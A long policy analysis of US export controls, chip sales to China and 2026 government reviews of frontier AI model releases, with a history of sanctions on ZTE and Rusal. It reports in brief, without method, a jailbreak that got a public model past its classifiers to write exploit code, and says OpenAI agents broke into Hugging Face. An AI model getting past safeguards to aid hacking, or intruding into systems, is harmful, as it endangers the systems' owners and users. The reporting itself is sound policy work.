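Four days before the year ran out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice extending the suspension to January 10, 2027. The notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gave no reason and did not mention China. BIS said there that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule, so the extension was not a response to evidence from exporters.

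China was more open about its side. On November 9 its commerce ministry extended a suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months. The ministry said it was carrying out an agreement from the two countries' eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Since the two extensions match almost to the day, the American one was very probably part of the same bargain, which is also the interpretation in DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

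The trade may have been sensible. A shortage of rare earths could stop production at American factories, including those that make weapons, and the government gave up a rule that had been in force for only six weeks. But whether Chinese subsidiaries can buy restricted goods now depends on how trade talks are going, and neither government has committed for more than two months.

The suspension of the affiliates rule is at least better designed than the non-enforcement of the diffusion rule, because the affiliates rule comes back into force if BIS does nothing by January 10. The diffusion rule would have stayed unenforced until an official decided to revive it. The advantage is modest because BIS can extend a suspension with a notice a few pages long.

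### Three prices and how they affect durability

These deals traded chip exports for different kinds of concessions, and the kind affects how long a rule, or an exemption from it, is likely to last.

Money for the treasury, such as the revenue shares on chip sales to China, is the easiest kind of return to see and count, and the kind American law restricts most directly, through the ban on licence fees and the Export Clause. If the chips sell, a future president might keep the exemption to preserve the income. But when they don't sell, as happened in China, the treasury would lose almost nothing if the ban were restored.

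Some concessions benefit the country, such as Emirati investment, help in a war and access to rare earths. These could be the greatest threat to a safety rule, because a president can bargain for them openly and defend the trade to voters, who may well approve. They also give a foreign government some say in the decision. If China got one control suspended by restricting rare earths, it has a reason to try it again with the next one. If chips arrive before a promised investment does, the investment can stall for years and the chips are hard to get back.

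A foreign government that seeks an exemption through public bargaining has to offer something that looks worthwhile for the whole United States. A private benefit to an official or the official's family can be much smaller because it only has to satisfy the recipient, and if it stays secret, nobody else can judge whether the exchange was fair. An exemption obtained this way may be less durable than one obtained through public concessions, since the next president gets nothing from it and may want to expose the deal. However, a stake in a family business lasts longer than a single payment and gives the official a reason to protect the exemption throughout the term.

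## How did approvals for releasing AI models work in 2026?

In the chip cases, companies and foreign governments wanted American officials to loosen existing controls. American AI developers, by contrast, had been free to release their models when they chose. But within four weeks in June and July 2026, officials restricted the newest models of two leading developers and then let both developers go ahead.

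The administration came to this late. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who worked on its AI strategy in the White House, recalls a draft executive order from about seven months earlier that called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion". Officials began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking.

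### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI models on May 21 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The change reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, but the order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30.

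The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold is also classified, so a developer may have to ask whether its model is above it. If it is, the developer can give the government early access and help officials choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else. This early release is meant to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool.

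The 30 days cover only the time before the model goes to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer than a month to release it to the public.

As worded in the Federal Register, the order's clause disclaiming any licensing requirement only prevents officials from using the section on frontier models as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. The order leaves agencies' existing statutory powers in place, including Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

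### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the order appeared. In February the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on American systems. The Center for American Progress attributes the designation to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such systems a day later. The administration later defended the designation in federal court.

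This history explains why some observers suspected retaliation as soon as they heard that Commerce, a different department, had singled out Anthropic in June. But it doesn't show why Commerce acted.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

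Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon took its concerns to the government. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

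At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The new licence requirement for foreign users covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, and it switched both models off worldwide.

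Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

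Anthropic later gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight completed it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

The tests are strong evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, though they come from the company that had the most to gain from them. They are weaker evidence about how much harm the next jailbreak could do. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Officials could reasonably have feared that someone who had found a minor jailbreak would soon find a serious one. If that was their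 reasoning, Lutnick did not say so in the letter.

### Was it an export?

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic's customers send the model text and get text back, but they never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which BIS had treated as a service outside its rules, and calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat such access as a release of technology. The government's best reply is that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But under the regulations, giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

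Lutnick had also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented, but said the finding of risk had a factual basis given the models' reported capabilities.

The controls were hard to reconcile with chip policy. In June 2026 a Chinese company could still legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, while a Canadian working for an American company needed a federal licence to use Fable 5. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

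Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. They also wanted to know whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before sending a formal order, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

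### How the models came back

In a letter on June 26, Lutnick told Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 without a licence to the American organisations listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. These organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

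The version with fewer safeguards returned first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since they could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter named three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

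Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted.

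Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, whose exact terms are not public. Lutnick's two later letters removed the need for a licence rather than granting one, so the outcome depended on talks with him instead of the interagency procedure for licence applications. He addressed both to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, although he had sent the original order to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei, whom the administration had targeted, in their negotiations.

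### GPT-5.6 and a request OpenAI could refuse

OpenAI received no such letter, but two offices in the White House, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to hold back a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

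On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI went along with the government's request because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

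Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, since nobody had cited a statute or threatened a penalty. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon and could not know what would happen if it refused.

Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the full launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI scheduled the launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the word "clearance" and told Axios that companies don't need permission (*Scoop*, 2026). That is legally true, but OpenAI had held the model back until officials were satisfied, so in practice their agreement was a release approval.

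### The framework nobody could photograph

In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Because only the test and the threshold were supposed to be classified, many people expected officials to publish the rest, but the officials refused. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

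Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. That sounds broader than the hacking abilities in the June order, but the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it, and log everyone who uses it. Various officials review the models, and no single office is in charge.

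The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd choice for safety, because a developer who discovers a problem can switch off a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already copied. The exemption may reflect the administration's wish to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, who favours open models, had met the president and Lutnick the week before. It is unclear whether Nvidia influenced the exemption.

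Even the companies involved were relying on memory a month after the August meeting, because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final document. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one person described the definition of a covered model as roughly the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia were among the companies that knew the details of the White House's AI review framework, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's site. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies the White House had not briefed would avoid government review because they knew too little about it. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued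 that secrecy favours the large developers that have read it. That advantage is probably modest for now, since smaller developers with weaker models seem to fall outside the framework anyway, but it would matter more to a new company whose model suddenly caught up.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking on its own risk scale. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, gave the model to selected organisations first, and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI attributed the delay to its own assessment. These precautions were close to what officials had asked for with GPT-5.6, so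 the company may have adopted the government's preferences or acted for its own reasons. While the government's framework stays secret, outsiders can't easily tell which. In October Conner was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models the framework covered and whether it allowed developers to share them with foreign governments.

### A real risk and an unknown standard

Prominent critics of the process accept that the danger was real. Ball considers the security concerns legitimate and thinks AI progress itself drove the government's response. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

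The order of events also supports the government's case. Amazon reported a jailbreak, Commerce restricted the models, Anthropic fixed the flaw, and Commerce withdrew the restriction. Officials also held back OpenAI, which had signed the kind of Pentagon contract that Anthropic had fought over. Fears about AI and hacking had a real basis, since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A defender of the June 12 letter could add that if Lutnick was wrong, Anthropic and its customers lost only 18 days, whereas wrongly leaving the models unrestricted could have given foreign intelligence services a powerful new tool.

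People are suspicious of the government mainly because Commerce did not publish a test that would explain why only Anthropic's models were restricted. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that some people saw a link to the "supply chain risk" designation. It argued that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other models might face the same restriction.

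The evidence fits a government that was both worried about hacking and hostile to Anthropic. OpenAI's case can't show whether the government treated the two companies equally, because Fable 5 was already public when the jailbreak came to light, while GPT-5.6 was still unreleased and OpenAI agreed to wait. A better comparison would be a company on good terms with the White House that released a model, faced a similar report and refused to act on it.

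### What Conner and Ball would do instead

Conner fears that a president could secretly misuse this power. For example, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the published rules would not prevent them.

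He wants Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law that lets the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. These safeguards would also cover restrictions on open models, and they would apply whatever legal authority officials used, which matters because Commerce got around the June order's promise of no licensing by using a different statute.

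Ball would give officials much less discretion. He argued in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew how a developer could win approval. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. That prediction failed within two weeks, when the government cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 for general release without a public standard. His complaint that the criteria were unclear has held up better, given how the framework defines a covered model.

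His plan starts from the safety frameworks that the leading developers already publish, as laws in California, New York and Illinois require. Private auditors would check whether each company follows its framework and how it governs its use of AI to build better AI. The government would license the auditors, much as it does in accounting. Certification could be compulsory, or it could bring benefits such as protection from some lawsuits or the right to sell to the government. The auditors would examine each company rather than each model, because developers produce many models and may soon update them continuously.

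Ball acknowledges that auditors would at first only hold companies to rules the companies had written themselves. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write better rules, and that auditors would learn how by working inside the laboratories. When he wrote this, he was about to join OpenAI, which he disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all expressed support for the broad idea. His plan would make it harder to punish one company by withholding approval for one model. But a hostile official could still pressure the auditors, who would need government licences, so the plan would work only if the licensing body were independent.

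Conner's plan does more to expose abuse after it happens, while Ball's gives officials fewer decisions to abuse. A country could combine the two, since even with good auditors it might still need an emergency power to stop a release.

### Cooperation in place of payment

Officials mostly used their discretion over chips to loosen controls, but they used their discretion over models to tighten controls. Anthropic wanted to regain what it had on June 11, and OpenAI wanted to go ahead with a launch it had already planned.

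Both companies let officials examine their models and accepted limits on who could use them, and Anthropic also retrained its classifier. Unlike a share of chip revenue, most of this cooperation addresses the danger, because testers with early access may find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's promise of compute most resembles a payment, since compute is expensive and "research" could cover many uses, but the company promised it for work on AI security.

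Officials could obtain this cooperation partly because delay is costly. Ball explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A delay of a few weeks can therefore do a company serious damage even if a court would eventually rule in its favor, so a polite request may work nearly as well as an order.

Cooperation is harder for outsiders to judge than money. Anyone can read the proclamation that set the 25 per cent duty on chips and work out roughly what a sale would yield. The terms of Anthropic's commitments are undisclosed, and Commerce alone decides whether the company has kept them. The government's access to future models depends on those promises and on its power to send another letter. A later commerce secretary could ask for more, or stop asking and let a model more dangerous than Fable 5 be released untested.

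## Were these decisions deals or ordinary changes of judgement?

Most of the decisions of 2025 and 2026 were probably partly deals and partly changes of judgement. Officials had serious arguments for letting China buy American chips, and a different president might have accepted them. But the government also asked for money, investment or diplomatic concessions in return, and President Trump's accounts held shares in Nvidia, the company with the most to gain.

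### The case for selling chips to China

The main argument for selling chips to China is that it would make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Gordon's *U.S.-China chip war* (2025). The stack includes Nvidia's software as well as its chips, and a developer who has built everything on that software can't easily move to Huawei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that without such sales Huawei would equip emerging markets too, in what he called a "digital Belt and Road", after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

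*Back to the Future*, an analysis of the H20 decision by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the Biden policy "freeze-in-place". That policy set a ceiling on the performance of chips sold to China and tightened it over time, even as Chinese chips improved. Trump's officials preferred a "sliding scale", on which the ceiling rises as Huawei catches up. They argued that a frozen ceiling speeds up Chinese chipmaking, because Huawei gets the whole Chinese market once it can beat the best chip Nvidia may sell there. A sliding scale could be a durable rule, since the ceiling would change only when the evidence about Chinese chips changed.

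But Rhodium points out that a sliding scale gives Beijing a new reason to support Huawei, because every better Huawei chip would push Washington to release a better Nvidia one. Chinese developers would also keep Huawei as a backup after three years of American restrictions. And the scale only works if officials know how many chips Huawei can make. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, while Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million of its best chips by July.

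Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion in 2025, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the last quarter before it stopped shipping (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Deliveries had evidently picked up since July, when the head of BIS said that very few chips had shipped. But this argument holds only if these were extra sales. With advanced factories sold out, Nvidia might have sold much of the same capacity to American customers.

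Huang presented Nvidia's case to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He argued that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The H200 rule roughly fits both principles, because it lets China buy an older chip in limited quantities.

The administration's last argument was that controls are legitimate bargaining chips. China supplies around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and when it held back exports in 2025, factories in the United States and Europe suffered. A government that refuses to trade any controls has less to offer in such a crisis. In July 2025 officials said for the first time that they had meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip, and Lutnick suggested that they had lifted it in return for rare-earth magnets. Yet in April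 officials had told Nvidia that the reason for the ban was the danger of a Chinese supercomputer, and in June Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

### What the critics fear

Jennifer Lind, who criticised the H20 arrangement as "personalist politics", called it "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". She worries that officials will stop asking what a chip would do for the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected that the arrangement rewards the government for granting licences. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, thought it signalled to allies and rivals that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

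A 25 per cent duty on $2.4 billion of quarterly sales illustrates Moolenaar's point. It raises $600 million if customs officers charge it on the full price, and an official who refuses licences on security grounds would have to give up that revenue. Bessent did little to calm such fears when he called the H20 arrangement a "beta test" and asked, "why not expand it?"

Some observers were less alarmed. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, thought the 15 per cent was an add-on to a decision the administration had already made in its trade talks with China. Officials promised the licences in July and settled the payment in August, which fits his view. If he is right, Nvidia's money did not secure the licences, though Chinese concessions may have. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, expected the backlash to discourage further weakening of the controls, but four months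 later the president approved the much stronger H200.

### The ballroom, the shares and the meetings

Huang told House investigators under oath on December 1, 2026, that someone from the White House had asked Nvidia in October 2025 to help pay for President Trump's ballroom on the site of the East Wing. CBS News and CNBC reported the testimony, and Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) recounts it. The caller described what other donors had done, and Nvidia's board chose the top tier, $25 million. Huang said it "didn't occur to me" to call the request inappropriate. NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside government.

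That October, Huang told reporters he was "delighted to be part of it" but did not give the amount, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Huang joins tech titans funding Trump's ballroom* (2025). Nvidia had asked for anonymity, and the White House left the company off its public list of donors. Fundraising records obtained by the Washington Post list 67 donations worth $333 million in total, so Nvidia gave about five times the average.

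The president approved the H200 about two months after the request. Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the decision, and Nvidia said its support for the country is "independent of any business interests". A spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke said of the president, "He can't be bought."

Some of the evidence suggests that Nvidia wasn't buying policy. Huang testified that Trump opened the bargaining over the H200 by asking for 50 per cent. Nvidia also failed to get permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, which Huang had said was up to Trump. Still, the White House asked for money while the president was deciding whether Nvidia could return to a huge market, and the company couldn't know what would happen if it refused.

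The president's accounts also bought $500,000 to $1 million of Nvidia shares on January 6, 2026, a week before BIS issued the H200 rule, and $1 million to $5 million more on February 10, according to NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations' Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026), which draws on his ethics filing. On the day of the second purchase, Vice President Vance announced the approval of 41,000 more Nvidia chips for a data centre in Armenia, according to a letter to the president from Senator Warren's office (2026).

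The White House referred questions to the Trump Organization, the president's family company, which replied that outside institutions have "sole and exclusive authority over all investment decisions" and that neither Trump nor his family plays a part. The filings don't show who chose each trade.

The timing of the trades is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump had announced the H200 decision on December 8, so it had been public for a month when his accounts bought shares in January. The accounts also made about 50 trades per market day that quarter, so some would come just before good news by chance.

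The size of the holding is more troubling. Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, three weeks after he approved the H200 (ABC News, *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock*, 2026). A Washington Post review put the holding at $13 million to $62 million in August 2026 (summarised in EconoTimes, *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock*, 2026). When Nvidia announced Huang's return as chief executive in November, its shares rose more than 30 per cent in a day, and Trump said he had "made the deal" to bring him back (Occhino, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, 2026). If the accounts still held as much as in August, they gained roughly $4 million to $19 million that day. Presidents are exempt from the conflict-of-interest law that binds their appointees, but even a president who never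 places a trade can see what he owns in his public filings.

Huang had unusual access as well. He met Trump at the White House on July 10, 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that officials had promised it H20 licences. Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Huang's efforts to persuade Trump on the H200 frustrated national security officials.

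But meeting Trump did not guarantee Huang a favorable decision. The two also met on January 31, 2025 (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*, 2025), and officials restricted the H20 ten weeks later. And a president has good reason to hear from the company that makes the chips.

### Four tests of motive

Outsiders can't read an official's mind, but they can ask four questions about a decision:

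- **Did new evidence about the risk come first?** An honest change of mind usually has a cause. An official who always thought a control was foolish could fail this test honestly, though.
- **Did the responsible staff recommend the change?** Specialists have seen the secret evidence. They can also be wrong, and a president is entitled to overrule them.
- **Was an unrelated benefit attached?** If so, the decision may still have come first and the benefit later, as Wang believes happened with the H20.
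- **Would a firm that offered nothing have been treated alike?** This comes closest to what people mean by a deal, but answering it requires a comparable firm that made no offer.

| Decision | New evidence first? | Staff recommended it? | Unrelated benefit? | Same treatment without an offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales allowed again, July to August 2025 | None made public | Unknown | Yes: 15 per cent of revenue and, by Lutnick's account, magnets | Unknown; AMD got the same terms but also agreed to pay |
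| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | None cited | Unknown | Yes: a truce with China | Yes for companies; doubtful for governments |
| H200 opened to review, December 2025 to January 2026 | Reports point both ways | Unknown; some security officials were reportedly unhappy | Yes: a 25 per cent payment | Unknown |
| Anthropic's models restricted and restored, June 2026 | Yes: a jailbreak, then a new safeguard | Unknown | Mostly no; the promised compute is a borderline case | Unknown; other models that could do the same task stayed available |
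| UAE freed from most licences, July 2026 | Partly: help against Iran, which says little about data-centre security | Unknown; officials had disputed earlier licences | Yes: promised investment; any role of the stake in the Trump family's company is unproven | Unknown; Saudi Arabia did not get the same status |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | None cited; a scandal came first | Unknown for BIS staff; the Treasury and National Security Council wrote it | None known | Mostly yes, with some exemptions |

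For the H200 entry on evidence, the reported White House comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's systems favoured selling. But according to Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026), people with knowledge of US intelligence told the New York Times that officials had warned Trump at least twice about the former Megaspeed executive with whom Huang had an affair. These people said she was reporting to Chinese intelligence.

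YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026), an advocacy site's summary of press reports, dates the first warning about her to late autumn 2025, around the time of the H200 decision. It says Trump chose not to act partly because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade with China. Trump says nobody flagged her as a possible spy. China denies the allegations, and the FBI has assessed that the intelligence does not show she is a Chinese officer or asset. A warning might therefore have deserved little weight.

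Nobody outside the government can say what the responsible staff recommended in any of the six cases, largely because officials don't publish internal advice. Lutnick may have to reveal some of it, as the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Knowing whether a decision was a deal isn't enough to judge whether it was fair or wise. The suspension of the affiliates rule is the clearest deal in the table, but it may be one of the easiest decisions to defend, because it applied to every company and there is no sign that any official gained personally. The Anthropic case looks more like a judgement about risk, yet it raises the most serious doubts about equal treatment.

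### Why motive may matter less than discretion

Even if every one of these decisions was honest, other companies still saw Nvidia give to the ballroom, Huang meet the president, and permission follow. They can't observe the motive, and even a small chance that gifts help is enough to make giving worthwhile. If access to China were worth $10 billion in profit to a company, a $25 million gift would break even if it raised the chance of approval by a quarter of one percentage point.

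Foreign governments can reason the same way. Once Lutnick linked the H20 to magnets, Beijing had grounds to keep using rare earths as leverage, whether or not he had given the real reason.

Motive still matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law and for predicting what would restore a control. An official who honestly overestimated Huawei's output would probably tighten the rules after seeing better figures, while one who sold permission may tighten them only if offered something better in return.

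This doesn't mean governments should never bargain with export controls. Rhodium distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those meant to hold back China's chipmaking, from "transactional" ones meant for bargaining, such as the 2025 restrictions on chip-design software. A government could use both kinds if others could tell them apart. But since officials changed their account of the H20 ban, companies and foreign governments have had reason to treat even a control with a security justification as an opening offer.

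## Which sanctions survived presidents who wanted a deal?

Presidents traded away economic restrictions long before anyone restricted AI chips. Most of the earlier cases involve sanctions, which cut a country, company or person off from American trade or finance. Some sanctions ended within months once a president wanted a deal, while others lasted for decades. Executive officials imposed some of them and Congress imposed others, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a rule's legal form affects how long it lasts.

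### ZTE escapes a ban in 89 days

In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted 380 violations of American export rules. BIS fined it and suspended a "denial order", which would have banned ZTE from any transaction involving goods, software or technology covered by those rules. ZTE then admitted that it had lied to BIS about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), it had given employees bonuses instead. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018, and by early May ZTE said its main operations had stopped.

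On May 13, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost", he wrote. Thompson Hine notes that law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this. In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security signed a new settlement, under which ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. The bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on July 13, 89 days after it began.

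The settlement was the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed on a foreign company, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018). It also required new compliance measures and ten years of probation, during which BIS could take the escrowed money and impose a ten-year ban. The fine and closer supervision addressed the offence, as ordinary enforcement would, but the president had promised relief before BIS settled the terms, and his stated reason had nothing to do with ZTE's conduct.

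Senators from both parties tried to restore the ban by adding it to the annual defence bill, which the Senate passed by 85 votes to 10. Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the provision. The final act only barred federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE and its larger rival Huawei, or from contractors who relied on that equipment. This procurement ban did much less damage to ZTE than the original ban, but it was a statute, so no president could end it with a settlement.

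The defence act in which Congress gave up overruling the president on ZTE also contained the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the executive permanent authority over export controls. The previous export statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the rules going with emergency powers.

### Rusal and a review that needed two-thirds

Congress had tried a more systematic approach with Russia. Section 216 of a 2017 sanctions act, known as CAATSA, requires a president to report to Congress before lifting certain Russia sanctions, waiving them for someone, or issuing a licence that significantly changes policy towards Russia. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reproduces the procedure:

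1. Congress has 30 days to review the report, or 60 if it arrives between July 10 and September 7. The president may not act in that time unless Congress passes a resolution of approval.
2. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must wait up to 12 more days.
3. If the president vetoes the resolution, there is a further wait of 10 days, in which Congress can try to override the veto.
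4. If the resolution becomes law, the president may not take the action. Otherwise the president may go ahead.

The main test was Rusal, a Russian aluminium giant. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, a billionaire with close ties to President Putin, and three companies linked to him, En+, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo. The designations of Deripaska and En+ rested on two executive orders, according to Hansson (2019). The Treasury then issued a series of temporary licences so existing customers could keep dealing with the companies.

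The companies and some European governments lobbied for months to have the sanctions eased, according to The Moscow Times' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019). Ireland's foreign minister said he was concerned about jobs, since Rusal owned a large alumina plant there.

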